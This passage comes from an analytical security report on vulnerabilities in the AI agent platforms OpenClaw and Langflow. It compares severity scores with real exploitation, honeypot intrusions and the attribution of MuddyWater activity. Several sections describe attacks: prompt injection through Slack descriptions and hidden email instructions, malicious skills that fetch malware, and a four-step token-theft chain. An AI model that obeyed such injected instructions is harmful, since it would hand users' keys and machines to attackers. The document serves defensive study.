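*OpenClaw's Hypergrowth*, an AI-generated summary of Steinberger's talk, reports that he also discussed a Belgian cybersecurity alert about a malicious website that could obtain the gateway token. The description matches CVE-2026-25253. According to the summary, he considered the attack impossible if people followed the recommended setup, which keeps the gateway on the local machine or a private network. AI Engineer's version says only that exposing the token this way conflicted with that setup.

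The stronger version is doubtful because the connection that leaks the token goes out from the victim's own browser. The gateway's default setting, which accepts only local connections, protects against strangers connecting from outside but does not stop this outgoing connection.

The attacker must still find a way to use the token, which is harder when the gateway is local. But Li and colleagues classify the flaw as cross-site WebSocket hijacking, in which a hostile web page uses the visitor's browser to open a connection to another service. Because the browser runs on the victim's machine or the same private network, it can reach a gateway that outsiders cannot. Keeping the gateway private would therefore have made an attack harder, but users needed to update to version 2026.1.29 to be reliably protected.

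Steinberger's argument also assumes that people use the recommended setup, but many did not. Scans had found more than 21,000 publicly reachable installations by 31 January, two days after the fixed version came out. Li and colleagues later cited outside figures of more than 500,000 internet-facing installations, over 30,000 with material risks and over 15,000 that attackers could exploit.

These figures measure different things. An installation can be reachable from the internet and still require a login, which may be why the last figure is only about 3% of the first. None of them shows what share of all users followed the advice, but even the lowest is a large number of machines.

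Some of those owners had made the obvious mistake of leaving their control pages open to the internet without a password. Tenable cites research by the security company SlowMist and others, who found many such pages. Other owners could have been exposed despite setting a password. People often put a reverse proxy, a program that receives outside traffic and passes it on, in front of a server. OpenClaw trusted connections from its own machine, so when the proxy ran there too, visitors from the internet could appear local and skip the login.

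The Belgian alert was therefore justified. Steinberger is right that owners can't tell from a base score whether their own setup is at risk, but he was wrong to describe the recommended setup as a safe exception in this case.

### Adjusting a score to one installation

CVSS's environmental metrics let a system's owner adjust a score for a particular setup. The owner can replace any of the analyst's assumptions and mark confidentiality, integrity or availability as more or less important than usual.

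Suppose an owner accepts VulnCheck's 3.1 assumptions about the archive flaw but knows that an attacker would need local access. This makes the attack harder, so the score falls from 7.5 to 6.2. If the agent also holds the keys to the owner's email and work accounts, an attack could do more harm, and the owner can mark confidentiality as highly important. The score then rises to 8.0, higher than the original 7.5.

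The difference is even larger for the permission flaw. An owner with no limited-access devices could set the flaw's impact to none, reducing the score from 9.9 to 0, while a company that relies on limited access could keep the 9.9. Environmental metrics can therefore fit both Steinberger's position and his critics'.

Public records contain hardly any of this information, because only the owner knows it. GCVE's records for the archive and memory flaws leave every environmental field undefined, along with the field for whether an exploit exists. Someone who installed OpenClaw to manage a calendar is unlikely to fill in the environmental fields. A company's security team could, but it would need to know which employees had installed OpenClaw and how.

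OpenClaw could help by including in each advisory adjusted scores for typical setups, such as a private single-user installation, a shared company gateway and a gateway on the public internet. Users would still have to work out which setup is closest to theirs, but they would not need to know the formula.

### Predictions and decisions

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), also run by FIRST, estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. Its model uses information such as the type of flaw, the age of the record and whether exploit code is public. It is trained on attacks that security companies have observed. FIRST updates the estimates daily.

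| Flaw | Highest CVSS score | EPSS estimate | Rank among all CVE records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive flaw (CVE-2026-28453) | 9.8 | 0.48% in mid-November | Above 42% |
| Memory flaw (CVE-2026-29609) | 8.7 | 0.76% in late September | Above 53% |
| Permission flaw (CVE-2026-33579) | 9.9 | 0.0%, soon after publication | Above 1% |

The flaw with the highest severity had the lowest predicted chance of attack. The estimates were made on different dates, and one made soon after publication is based on little evidence, so their exact order means little, but all three are low. At 0.48%, about one in 200 such flaws would be expected to face attempted attacks over a month. Segal and colleagues found the same contrast between high severity and low predicted exploitation across GitHub's advisories generally.

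A low EPSS estimate is weaker evidence of safety for OpenClaw than for a common web server, because security companies mostly observe attacks on servers and company networks. They may have no record of a theft from one person's laptop. EPSS also requires a CVE number, so it could not score the many OpenClaw advisories that had none in the early months.

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) replaces the numerical score with a series of decisions. CISA uses it for its published assessments of exploitation, automation and control. An organization adds its own assessment of how important the affected system is to its work and to public safety. The result is a recommendation, ranging from tracking the flaw to acting on it immediately.

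CISA's analysts recorded no exploitation of the archive flaw. They judged that attackers could not automate an attack on it and would gain only partial control. The NVD scored the flaw 9.8 on the assumption that a remote attacker could take over without anyone's help, which fits poorly with both judgments. CISA gave the same answers for the memory flaw, except that it judged that attackers could automate an attack. It recorded a public demonstration of the file-reading flaw in the canvas feature.

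These answers are more useful than the scores for deciding what to fix first, because users can see why a flaw is urgent. But they can go out of date and are not always consistent. In the memory flaw's record, CISA tagged the OpenClaw advisory as exploit material but left the exploitation answer at "none", even though SSVC has a separate answer for flaws that have been publicly demonstrated.

### Prompt injection and combined flaws

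All of these systems assess specific flaws, so none can measure how easily someone could manipulate an agent in general. Even when a prompt injection has a CVE record, the metrics are hard to apply. An analyst has to decide whether persuading the model is easy or difficult, which depends on the owner's choice of model and the attacker's wording. The analyst also has to decide whether a user who asks the agent to read an email counts as taking part in the attack.

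An analyst could defend any of three CVSS version 3.1 scores for a flaw that lets a remote attacker with no account take over the machine through a hidden instruction. The score is 9.8 if the analyst rates the attack as easy and assumes no user action. It falls to 8.1 if the analyst rates the attack as difficult, and to 7.5 if the analyst also counts the user's request as an action.

OpenClaw's published scores vary even more. The tracker lists a score of 3.7 for the flaw that copied Slack channel descriptions into the model's base instructions, although the flaw's title mentions remote code execution. The flaw that inserted the working folder's name into the prompt scored 8.6. Both flaws could turn text that an attacker might control into an instruction to the model. A stranger would probably find it harder to choose a folder name on someone's machine than to write a Slack channel description,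 so the folder flaw's higher score is difficult to justify.

EPSS does not help much, because attack-detection systems can fail to distinguish an injected instruction from normal use of the agent. SSVC's automation criterion is relevant, since an attacker can email the same hidden instruction to thousands of people, but the analyst still has to judge how reliably different models would follow it.

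Combined flaws are easier to score. FIRST's guidance for version 3.1 lets an analyst rate a chain of flaws as a single attack, based on how hard it is to get in through the first flaw and how much damage can be done through the last. In the February gateway attack, the flaw that sent the token to an address the attacker chose scored 7.6. The approval flaw scored 9.4, on the assumption that the attacker already had valid gateway credentials. The first flaw could supply those credentials, so the whole chain did not require an account.

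A CVE record normally covers one flaw, and nobody is responsible for publishing a score for flaws used in combination. EPSS scores and CISA's published SSVC assessments are also tied to individual CVE records. A company could make its own SSVC assessment and decide that two flaws together need urgent attention, but someone would first have to notice that an attacker could combine them.

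## Which flaws attackers have exploited, and whether severity predicted it

OpenClaw has far more CVE records than Langflow, but nearly all the public evidence of attackers exploiting software flaws concerns Langflow. By June 2026, *npm openclaw Vulnerabilities* counted 401 CVE records for OpenClaw, with an average score of 7.0. Attack code was publicly available for eleven of them, but none were in the KEV catalog. CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026) found six Langflow flaws in the 27 August version of the catalog.

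CISA's assessments of individual OpenClaw flaws are consistent with this. GCVE (2026) describes a flaw that let a logged-in operator read files elsewhere on the gateway's machine. Another GCVE record describes a flaw that let a trusted operator load plugin code OpenClaw's security scan had not checked. CISA's analysts judged in June that the plugin flaw could give an attacker total control, but they recorded no exploitation of either flaw and did not think attackers could automate the attacks. CISA may have added an OpenClaw flaw to the catalog since then.

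### Langflow's exploited flaws

VulnCheck lists 12 exploited Langflow flaws, twice as many as the *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog*, which CISA describes as "the authoritative source" on exploited vulnerabilities. Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity published VulnCheck's list in August in *Same Target, Different Playbooks*. Only one of the 12 flaws was known to be exploited before 2026.

| Flaw | Type of weakness | CVSS score | Added by VulnCheck | Added by CISA |
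|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-3248 | Missing login check | 9.8 | 12 April 2025 | 5 May 2025 |
| CVE-2025-34291 | Faulty check of a request's origin | 9.4 | 23 January 2026 | 21 May 2026 |
| CVE-2026-0770 | Use of untrusted code | 9.8 | 14 February 2026 | 21 July 2026 |
| CVE-2026-33017 | Code injection | 9.3 | 19 March 2026 | 25 March 2026 |
| CVE-2026-21445 | Missing login check | 8.8 | 9 April 2026 | Not listed |
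| CVE-2026-5027 | Path traversal | 8.8 | 8 June 2026 | Not listed |
| CVE-2026-0769 | Code injection | 9.8 | 24 June 2026 | Not listed |
| CVE-2026-55255 | Authorization bypass | 8.4 | 26 June 2026 | 7 July 2026 |
| CVE-2024-37014 | Code injection | 9.8 | 1 August 2026 | Not listed |
| CVE-2026-9198 | Code injection | 9.8 | 4 August 2026 | 4 August 2026 |
| CVE-2026-55450 | Exposure of sensitive information | 9.3 | 9 August 2026 | Not listed |
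| CVE-2026-33497 | Path traversal | 8.7 | 11 August 2026 | Not listed |

These are listing dates, not the dates of the first attacks. CISA listed CVE-2026-9198 on the same day as VulnCheck but took 157 days longer to list CVE-2026-0770. It listed CVE-2025-34291, which the Iranian group MuddyWater has exploited, 118 days after VulnCheck did.

### CVE-2025-3248 and the 20-hour attack

CVE-2025-3248 was in the part of Langflow that checks code submitted by users. Anyone who could reach the server could run their own code on it with a crafted request, without logging in. Intruder's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025) dates the CVE record to 7 April 2025, and VulnCheck listed the flaw as exploited five days later. CISA did the same in May and gave federal agencies three weeks to deal with it. Langflow 1.3.0 fixed the flaw, but attackers were still using it against VulnCheck's honeypots a year later. In November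 2026, posts collected by Intruder described a new attack on one of the honeypots, from an internet address that Microsoft had linked to a campaign run with AI agents.

CVE-2026-33017 affected a feature that lets people without accounts run public flows, the diagrams that Langflow executes. A visitor's request could include a new definition of the flow, and the server would run any Python code in it without a sandbox. According to Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026), the advisory appeared on GitHub at 20:05 UTC on 17 March. Sysdig recorded the first attempted attack at 16:04 the next day, just under 20 hours later.

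Sysdig set up vulnerable Langflow servers with several cloud providers within hours of the advisory. It found no public attack code on GitHub when attackers first tried to exploit the flaw, so they probably worked out the method from the advisory, which named the vulnerable address and explained how to insert code.

Attacks on the honeypots came from six IP addresses in the first 48 hours. Four of them sent the same test command using a scanning tool called Nuclei, and Sysdig thought they probably belonged to one operator. Attacks from the other two used custom scripts and sent stolen data to the same server, so those addresses may also have belonged to one person. The attacker using one of these two addresses copied a honeypot's environment variables, which often include database passwords and cloud keys, and read its configuration files.

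These attackers were searching for any vulnerable server, and nothing suggests they had chosen particular victims. Their speed still matters to defenders because organizations typically take about 20 days to install a fix, according to Sysdig.

### The dates for CVE-2026-5027

CVE-2026-5027 was a flaw in how Langflow handled uploaded files. An attacker could put a path in a file's name to make the server save the file outside the intended folder. Tenable (2026), the security company that found the flaw, advises upgrading to version 1.9.0 or later.

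Accounts of how long the fix took disagree. The Stack reported in June that Langflow's maintainers took six months to acknowledge the flaw and release a fix. Six months from January would be July, but the same article says that version 1.9.0 had already fixed it. The Hacker News (2026) gives a more precise timeline, and the other records fit it:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January and February | Tenable tries three times to contact the maintainers |
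| 27 March | Tenable publishes the flaw |
| 15 April | Langflow releases the fix in version 1.9.0 |
| 20 May | An intruder uses the flaw to take control of a VulnCheck honeypot |
| 8 June | VulnCheck lists the flaw as exploited |
| 9 June | VulnCheck describes the exploitation publicly |

The fix therefore came about three months after Tenable first tried to make contact, and users had no official fix for the 19 days after Tenable published. MITRE's *Langflow* (2026), the official CVE record, confirms the publication date and shows that Tenable reserved the CVE number and published the record within four minutes. CrowdSec dates version 1.9.0 to 14 April, but the one-day difference barely changes these intervals. The Stack's figure may come from the maintainers' confirmation of the fix, which Tenable passed on to The Hacker News only in June.

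The exploitation dates also refer to different events. VulnCheck listed the flaw the day its staff investigated the honeypot, 19 days after the intruder had gained control. The company's first public description mentioned only test files written by attackers, but this intruder had already installed a program to steal credentials. By 20 May the fix had been available for five weeks, so the known attacks affected only people who had not updated.

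CISA still had not added the flaw to its catalog by 27 August. The catalog had six Langflow entries on that date, which were the other flaws marked in the table of VulnCheck's list. A company that waited for CISA to list the flaw would have had no deadline for fixing it.

### From June to November

On 25 June Sysdig saw an operator try to exploit CVE-2026-55255, which let one Langflow user run another user's flow. Sysdig published its findings on 26 June, and VulnCheck listed the flaw the same day. CISA listed it on 7 July.

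IBM, which owns the company behind Langflow, disclosed CVE-2026-9198 on 2 July. Field Effect's *Langflow vulnerability chain under active exploitation* (2026) describes public attack code that combined two weaknesses. The attacker first got an administrator's token from Langflow's automatic login, then used it to run commands through the endpoint that checks code. CVE-2025-3248 had affected the same endpoint a year earlier, and the token made it exploitable again.

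Version 1.10.1 fixed CVE-2026-9198, which CISA listed on 4 August. CSA Singapore's *Active exploitation of Critical Vulnerability in IBM Langflow OSS* (2026) warned two days later that the attack worked against default installations. Field Effect noted that neither IBM nor CISA had named an attacker or described the attacks.

CVE-2026-0768 was another flaw in the code checker. According to SecurityWeek's *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability*, a researcher reported it in July 2025 through the Zero Day Initiative, which buys vulnerability reports and passes them to software makers. It became public in January 2026 with no fix available and affected releases up to 1.4.2. VulnCheck noticed attacks only in late August, shortly after Reiter and colleagues published their list, so this was at least the thirteenth exploited Langflow flaw. VulnCheck's honeypots in Britain recorded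 more than 360 attempts, mostly from Russian addresses. Attackers can rent servers anywhere, so the addresses don't establish who was responsible. The attackers searched for environment variables, secret keys and ways to log in to the server remotely.

The time between disclosure and attack therefore varied from 20 hours to about seven months. Attackers also took months to exploit CVE-2026-33497, which let anyone read the key that Langflow uses to sign its login tokens and then use it to log in as an administrator. GitHub published an advisory on 20 March that included a one-line attack. A ready-made test for the Nuclei scanner appeared on 13 July, and VulnCheck listed the flaw as exploited on 11 August. CrowdSec, which collects reports from its users' servers, saw its first attempt on 19 August. Some attackers apparently wait until a standard scanning tool includes a test for a flaw, even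 when the advisory contains everything they need.

Attacks continued in the autumn. eSecurity Planet's *Critical Langflow Flaw Under Attack* (2026) reported attempts to exploit a critical flaw in mid-October. Later that month, the security company Rapid7 added six Langflow exploits to Metasploit, its widely used toolkit for testing and breaking into systems. One uses CVE-2026-10134, which has the maximum score of 10.0 (Ferris, *Metasploit Ships Six Exploit Modules for Langflow*, 2026). An exploit's inclusion in Metasploit shows that it works, but not that anyone has used it against a victim.

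On 28 October IBM disclosed four more flaws, two of which scored 9.8 and could be exploited without an account. Cornelißen (2026), in *Langflow*, notes that they affected every version from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8. A third flaw, scored 8.8, let someone with a basic account make Langflow's built-in AI assistant write and submit code containing system commands. Users who had installed the summer's fixes needed to update again, to version 1.13.0.

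### What VulnCheck's honeypots recorded

VulnCheck's honeypots were real, vulnerable copies of Langflow, so its researchers could watch what intruders did after breaking in. An imitation server would have recorded only the first request. Across the honeypots, Reiter and colleagues counted more than 15,000 successful attempts using three flaws: CVE-2025-3248, CVE-2026-0769 and CVE-2026-5027. They also described two intrusions in detail.

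On 12 May, VulnCheck started a server running Langflow 1.6.9 with automatic login on. Eight days later, an intruder looking for credentials used CVE-2026-5027 to get in. Over the following days the intruder installed remote-access software, programs for passing traffic through the server and a Python script for collecting passwords and keys. On 29 May the intruder set a program to restart every hour. The next day, the credential script took about 20 seconds to run and send off the results. On 8 June, VulnCheck found that the server was also taking instructions through IRC, an old chat system that attackers often use to control machines.

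The other intruder wanted computing power. On 22 April this attacker used CVE-2025-3248 to get into a honeypot and left a marker file. That honeypot must have run a version older than 1.3.0, over a year out of date. The attacker added more tools in May and on 29 May began mining Monero, a cryptocurrency that ordinary computers can produce. On 10 June the attacker turned off the server's audit log, which left VulnCheck with less information about what happened next. The attacker used CVE-2026-0769 on 23 June to install another program, then scanned for more targets and connected from the honeypot to another machine.

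The two intrusions overlapped for several weeks and had different purposes, but Reiter and colleagues concluded that both attackers wanted money. The researchers do not explain how they linked all the activity on the mining server to one attacker. Almost four weeks passed between the first break-in and the next recorded step, and anyone on the internet could have used the same flaw during that time, so someone else may have carried out some of the later steps.

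The figure of 15,000 counts successful attacks on honeypots rather than compromised companies. Honeypots are servers that VulnCheck had deliberately left vulnerable, and one automated program can attack the same one thousands of times. They also don't show how many owners of real servers had installed the fix, blocked outside access or stored anything worth stealing. An attacker targeting a particular company has no reason to visit a honeypot.

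Honeypots can also affect how fast the list of exploited flaws grows. VulnCheck started running its Langflow honeypots in 2026, the same year its list grew from 1 flaw to 12. Attackers were clearly more interested in Langflow by then, since Sysdig and CrowdSec also saw attacks. But some of the increase probably came from better observation, and earlier attacks may have gone unnoticed.

CrowdSec recorded 275 internet addresses trying to exploit CVE-2026-33497 in the second half of August but could not confirm that any of the attempts succeeded. Most of the addresses it had on file for the flaw belonged to Amazon's cloud service in Dublin, where one person can rent many addresses, so CrowdSec warns against counting each address as a separate attacker.

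### Why attackers choose Langflow

Langflow's automatic login, which was on by default, gave an access token to anyone who requested one, so attackers often didn't need an account to exploit a flaw that officially required one. Caitlin Condon of VulnCheck wrote in a LinkedIn post quoted by The Hacker News that one request was enough to get a token for attacking CVE-2026-5027.

Langflow also has to check and run the Python components that its users write. An attacker who reaches those functions can use them directly, which helps explain why the attacks of 2025 and 2026 involved the same code checker.

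Sysdig points out that Langflow servers hold keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud, along with database passwords. Attackers can sell the keys or use them to run up charges on the owner's account. They can also use the server to mine cryptocurrency or attack other machines.

Attackers can also find these servers easily. Reiter and colleagues note that Langflow is designed to share its flows over the internet, including through a public page where visitors can try them. Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular told The Stack that teams often put such tools online "because someone needed to demo a flow to a stakeholder", and that nobody then took responsibility for updating them. OpenClaw, by contrast, accepts only local connections by default.

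The number of Langflow servers at risk is unclear. The Hacker News cites a Censys count of about 7,000 exposed servers, but Hexnode notes that this included old scan results. Reiter and colleagues found only hundreds that were still active and vulnerable. Even a few hundred would be worth attacking, because a scanner can try them all in minutes.

### The flaw scored 9.3 and the flaw scored 9.9

Clark (2026), in *Understanding Langflow CVE-2026-55255*, describes an operator who had attacks ready for two Langflow flaws. CVE-2026-33017, scored 9.3, let an attacker run code on the server without logging in. CVE-2026-55255 was scored higher, at 9.9, but an attacker needed both a login and the identifier of another user's flow to exploit it. Langflow did not check who owned a flow before running it, so the attacker could use that user's stored keys. The identifiers are too long to guess, but a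 separate part of Langflow would list them.

On 22 June, the operator tried the code-running flaw six times against an exposed Langflow server that Sysdig was monitoring. On 25 June, the operator requested the server's list of flows. Twenty seconds later, the operator sent two requests that used the 9.9 flaw and identifiers from that list, with the instruction "leak api keys". A few hours later, the operator launched roughly four more waves of attacks on the 9.3 flaw, each trying to make the server download a program. The operator kept trying even though the download never worked, which suggests an unattended automated script.

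Clark concludes that attackers look for the most return for the least effort. On a server with one owner, the 9.9 flaw gives an attacker nothing extra, because the 9.3 flaw already lets them run code and read the stored keys. On a hosting service with many customers, the 9.9 flaw could be worse. If the service confines each customer's code to a sandbox, the 9.3 flaw gives an attacker access only to their own sandbox, while the 9.9 flaw exposes another customer's data through what looks like a normal request. A hosting company would therefore be right to treat the 9.9 flaw as critical.

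In this case, a higher score did not lead the operator to put in more effort. One case cannot show what most attackers prefer, and this operator might have acted differently on a server with many customers. The wider record supports Clark to some extent, since he reports that attackers had exploited the 9.3 flaw thousands of times and found no earlier reports of attacks on the other flaw. But attackers had known about the 9.3 flaw since March, so they had also had time to add it to their tools.

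The 9.9 and the 9.3 are closer than they look. Clark's 9.9 uses CVSS 3.1, which gives 9.8 to an attack that takes over a server without a login or any user action, so the 9.3 probably comes from version 4.0. On the same scale, the scores would differ by only 0.1. The 9.9 also depends on the assumption that the damage spreads beyond Langflow's own area of control. Without that assumption, the formula gives 8.3, close to the 8.4 on VulnCheck's list. For a server with one owner, the scores would then correctly rank the code-running flaw first.

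### How well the scores predicted attacks

All 12 flaws on VulnCheck's August list had high or critical scores, so severity was of some use as a guide. A company that fixed every Langflow flaw scored 7.0 or above would have covered all 12, but fixing only the critical ones would have missed four, including CVE-2026-5027.

CVE-2026-5027 has a score of 8.8, which the version 3.1 formula gives to a complete takeover by someone with a low-privilege account. Because Langflow gave tokens to anyone by default, 9.8 would have better described an ordinary installation. Kodem's *CVE-2026-33309* (2026) appears to describe the same upload flaw under another number, with a score of 9.9. VulnCheck's list contains only CVE-2026-5027, which has the lower score.

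EPSS, the attack-prediction score, did no better at first. Around the end of March, CVELogic's *CVE-2026-5027* (2026) put the probability of attack at 0.03% and rated the flaw "Low Risk". After the attacks became known, Shodan's *Vulnerability Details CVE-2026-5027* showed 31.4%, higher than for 98% of flaws, while the CVSS score was still 8.8. The increase came too late to warn anyone before the first break-in. One missed attack does not show that EPSS is poor overall, because most flaws with such low estimates are never attacked.

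Severity was also a poor predictor of which exploited flaws CISA listed. The six Langflow flaws in CISA's catalog had an average score of 9.4 on VulnCheck's list, and the six not in the catalog averaged 9.2. These averages are rough because VulnCheck's list mixes CVSS versions.

The comparison with OpenClaw is a stronger argument against ranking flaws by severity alone. Several OpenClaw flaws scored above 9, including the permission flaw at 9.9, yet CISA had listed none of them by June. To exploit many of them, an attacker needed an account on a gateway that outsiders usually could not reach, or a model that followed the attacker's instructions. Langflow's flaws were on servers that anyone could find, and exploiting them often required no account. These conditions would have been a better guide to the attacks than the difference between scores of 9.3 and 9.9.

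A proper test would compare the exploited Langflow flaws with all those that nobody exploited, and measure how heavily attackers used each one. The KEV catalog shows only whether a flaw is listed, not how heavily it was used. When VulnCheck listed CVE-2026-55255, the only public evidence was two requests from one operator, but the flaw has the same status as one that attackers had used thousands of times.

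### Flare's claim of widespread OpenClaw exploitation

In *Widespread OpenClaw Exploitation by Multiple Threat Groups*, Cheek (2026) reported that attacks began within 72 hours of OpenClaw suddenly becoming popular, and referred to "over 30,000 exposed instances". Cheek wrote the February report for Flare, a security company that sells monitoring of criminal forums and exposed systems.

Cheek attributes the 30,000 to Flare's intelligence but doesn't explain how they were counted. Bitsight had found a similar number of publicly reachable installations, so the figure may come from a similar scan. The report also cites a search on Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, that found more than 312,000 machines with port 18789 open. That is OpenClaw's default network port, but other programs can use it too, and an OpenClaw gateway that answers on it may still require a login.

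Neither number counts compromised machines, and Flare did not publish one that does. An exposed installation is one that an attacker can reach. To show a compromise, investigators would need evidence from the machine or its accounts, such as malware, an unfamiliar login or the use of a stolen key.

The report has better evidence of malicious skills. In a campaign called ClawHavoc, first detected on 29 January, attackers disguised skills on ClawHub as useful tools, such as a cryptocurrency wallet tracker. The skills' instructions included a command that downloaded malware when users ran it. The malware stole data from Macs or recorded keystrokes on Windows. Flare also published screenshots of activity by an account called Hightower6eu, which Cheek linked to mass publication of such skills. At the time, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish a skill without review.

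Cheek connects ClawHavoc to CVE-2026-25253, the flaw that leaked a gateway token when a user clicked a link. But the attack as described doesn't need that flaw, because users run the malware themselves, so installing the fixed version of OpenClaw would not have protected them. The campaign is evidence that criminals attacked OpenClaw's users, but not that they exploited CVE-2026-25253.

Attacks of this kind continued after February. In June, *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported more harmful skills, including two that stole information from Macs. A malicious skill has no CVE record unless it also exploits a software flaw, so the KEV catalog would not include these attacks however many people they harmed.

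Cheek suggests that government hackers and criminals are watching agent platforms, but concedes that "formal attribution remains limited" and names no state-linked group.

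## State-linked groups that have exploited or studied agent frameworks

The best-documented state-linked case involves MuddyWater, an Iranian espionage group that searched for vulnerable Langflow servers in early 2026 and reportedly broke into networks through them. Groups linked to North Korea and China have used AI to study software flaws, and some attackers have tried using OpenClaw as a tool. The strength of the evidence in each case depends on what investigators saw and how they identified those responsible.

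### How analysts attribute an attack

Investigators start with the traces an attacker leaves behind, such as malware, internet addresses, stolen files and the digital certificates that make a program look legitimate. They compare these with traces from earlier attacks and, if enough match, assign the new attack to the same group. Linking that group to a government is a separate step, and the evidence may include the choice of victims, the attackers' working hours or secret intelligence that private companies do not have.

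In 2022 U.S. Cyber Command and other US and UK agencies called MuddyWater "a subordinate element" within Iran's Ministry of Intelligence and Security. They said it had run campaigns for the ministry since about 2018, against targets such as telecommunications, defence and oil companies on four continents. A company that matches a new attack to MuddyWater's tools can rely on that statement to link the group to Iran.

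Linking an intrusion to a particular group can still be difficult. Rapid7, a security company, investigated an intrusion that looked like the work of the Chaos ransomware gang. The attackers contacted employees through Microsoft Teams, persuaded them to share their screens and collected their passwords. They copied data and installed remote-management software so that they could return, but they never encrypted any files, which ransomware gangs usually do to pressure victims. A code-signing certificate and the servers that controlled the malware pointed to MuddyWater. Rapid7 made the link with "moderate confidence", meaning that the evidence supports the conclusion but leaves room for another explanation.

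Shared tools are another problem. *The Water Is So Muddy That You Can't See Clearly The Big* (k3yp0d, 2026) describes data from the security company SentinelOne about Tsundere, malware that appeared in criminal attacks. Some Tsundere infections led to someone operating the victim's machine by hand with MuddyWater's known tools and servers. MuddyWater could be buying access from criminals, sharing a supplier with them or committing crimes itself. Whichever is true, an investigator who finds only Tsundere cannot tell whether the attack was espionage or ordinary crime.

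According to Cyber Command's notice, MuddyWater can pass stolen data and access to other hackers as well as to the Iranian government. The people who break into a network may therefore not be the ones who later use that access.

### Four different acts

A headline about state hackers "targeting" an agent framework could refer to any of four acts, each with its own kind of evidence.

| Act | Evidence that would show it | What the evidence leaves open |
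|---|---|---|
| Searching a framework for unknown flaws | Notes, prompts or test code aimed at the framework, or an attack through a flaw that nobody had reported | Whether the group attacked any real users |
| Scanning for exposed installations | Lists of targets or the output of a scanning program | Whether the group tried to get in |
| Exploiting a known flaw | Records of the attack, commands run on the victim's server or data taken from it | Whether the attack succeeded, if the only records are of attempts |
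| Using a framework as an attack tool | The framework's settings and session logs | Whether the framework has any flaw |

Each of these acts calls for a different response. Installing updates protects against a known flaw but not against one that only the attacker knows about. Taking a server off the public internet hides it from scans. Maintainers can do little to stop attackers from using a framework as a tool, because anyone can download and run open-source software.

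### How CVE-2025-34291 works

Obsidian Security disclosed the Langflow flaw CVE-2025-34291 in December 2025. According to The Hacker News (2026), it combines three weaknesses: overly permissive rules for requests from other websites, no protection against forged requests, and a part of Langflow that runs code by design.

A page on one site can make the browser send a request to another site, but it normally cannot read the reply. Cross-origin resource sharing (CORS) lets a server make exceptions for sites it trusts, and Langflow's default settings made these exceptions far too broad. Langflow also lacked protection against cross-site request forgery, in which a hostile page sends a request that appears to come from a logged-in user. CrowdSec's *CVE-2025-34291 Exploited in the Wild* (2026) adds that the SameSite attributes on Langflow's login cookie contributed to the vulnerability. These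 attributes tell the browser whether to attach a cookie to requests triggered by another site.

An attack has four steps:

1. Someone who is logged in to Langflow opens a malicious web page in the same browser.
2. The page makes the browser contact Langflow, and the browser attaches the person's login cookie.
3. The page obtains a refresh token, which Langflow uses to keep people logged in, and passes it to the attacker.
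4. The attacker logs in as that person and submits Python code, which Langflow runs.

The third weakness is largely an intended feature, since people install Langflow to run code. It becomes dangerous because the other two weaknesses let an outsider use it. The outsider can then also take the keys stored in the workspace.

Langflow 1.7 has safer default settings. Owners of older versions could protect themselves by refusing logged-in requests from other sites or by listing the sites they trusted.

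The attack closely resembles the one on OpenClaw's control page, in which a link made the victim's browser leak a gateway token. Both attacks require a person to open something.

### CrowdSec's sightings in January

CrowdSec saw attackers exploiting the flaw from 23 January 2026 and said it was the first to confirm the exploitation. It expected CISA to add the flaw to the KEV catalog soon, but CISA took almost four months to do so.

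CrowdSec named no group and could hardly have identified one from its data. The victim's browser sends the hostile request, so the internet address that a defender records belongs to the victim. All the addresses CrowdSec saw were residential, which fits this explanation. For the same reason, CrowdSec could not measure the size of the campaign. It thought the operation was "probably being orchestrated at a professional scale" because there were so many victims, but it did not publish the number. Criminals can also work at a professional scale, so this does not establish a link to a state.

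Residential addresses may also appear because attackers often send their traffic through other people's home connections to hide where it comes from. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a Chinese-linked group, APT27, that used Google's Gemini model to help write software for managing what appeared to be such a network. The software supported routers and mobile Wi-Fi devices, and passed traffic through three of them in turn. If the January attackers used a similar network, some of CrowdSec's "victims" were only relays. CrowdSec's data does not link the January attacks to Iran.

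### The exposed MuddyWater server

The link to Iran comes from servers that MuddyWater mistakenly left open to outsiders. Ctrl-Alt-Intel's *MuddyWater Exposed*, published on 4 March 2026, analyses those servers. Files from an attacker's own server can reveal much more than a victim's logs because they may show the tools, the list of targets and the stolen data together.

SOC Prime's *MuddyWater Exposed* (2026) summarises what the investigators recovered from a rented server in the Netherlands. It held three custom programs for controlling infected machines, called KeyC2, PersianC2 and ArenaC2, and other programs for installing malware. MuddyWater had scanned widely for flaws in public-facing systems, exploited some of them and tried common passwords on large numbers of accounts. Some of its malware looked up the address of its control server in a smart contract, a small program stored on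 the Ethereum blockchain. Defenders can't easily delete such a contract, and the attackers can update the address in it whenever they lose a server.

Securitricks' *MuddyWater Exposed* (2026), another summary of the findings, lists targets in Israel, Jordan, Egypt, the United Arab Emirates, Portugal and the United States. The targets were in government, defence, finance, health, transport and technology. According to k3yp0d, the files also tied MuddyWater directly to Tsundere, which analysts had previously seen mainly in criminal attacks.

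A second company reached similar conclusions in April. Oasis Security's *Multi-Stage Cyber Campaign Targeting Middle Eastern Critical Sectors* (2026) describes attackers who scanned more than 12,000 systems for at least five recently published flaws. One was CVE-2025-34291, and the others were in the office automation tool n8n, the email server SmarterMail, the web toolkit Laravel Livewire and a remote-management product.

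Oasis Security and Securitricks probably examined the same server, which would mean their reports are not separate confirmations. The server Oasis Security examined was in the Netherlands, and its IP address also appears in Securitricks' list of MuddyWater's servers.

Oasis Security was also more cautious about who was responsible, calling the methods "consistent with" MuddyWater's, partly because the control programs on the server resembled ArenaC2. If ArenaC2 first became known through Ctrl-Alt-Intel's investigation of the same machine, that resemblance adds little evidence. Oasis Security also noted that it first saw the activity in early February, shortly before tensions in the Middle East escalated. That timing fits an Iranian operation, but also many other attackers.

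### Whether MuddyWater broke in through Langflow

The Hacker News, citing Ctrl-Alt-Intel, reported that MuddyWater had used CVE-2025-34291 to gain initial access to target networks. If so, this is the clearest known case of a state-linked group breaking in through an agent framework. But the other accounts of the investigation offer more support for the scanning than for a successful Langflow attack.

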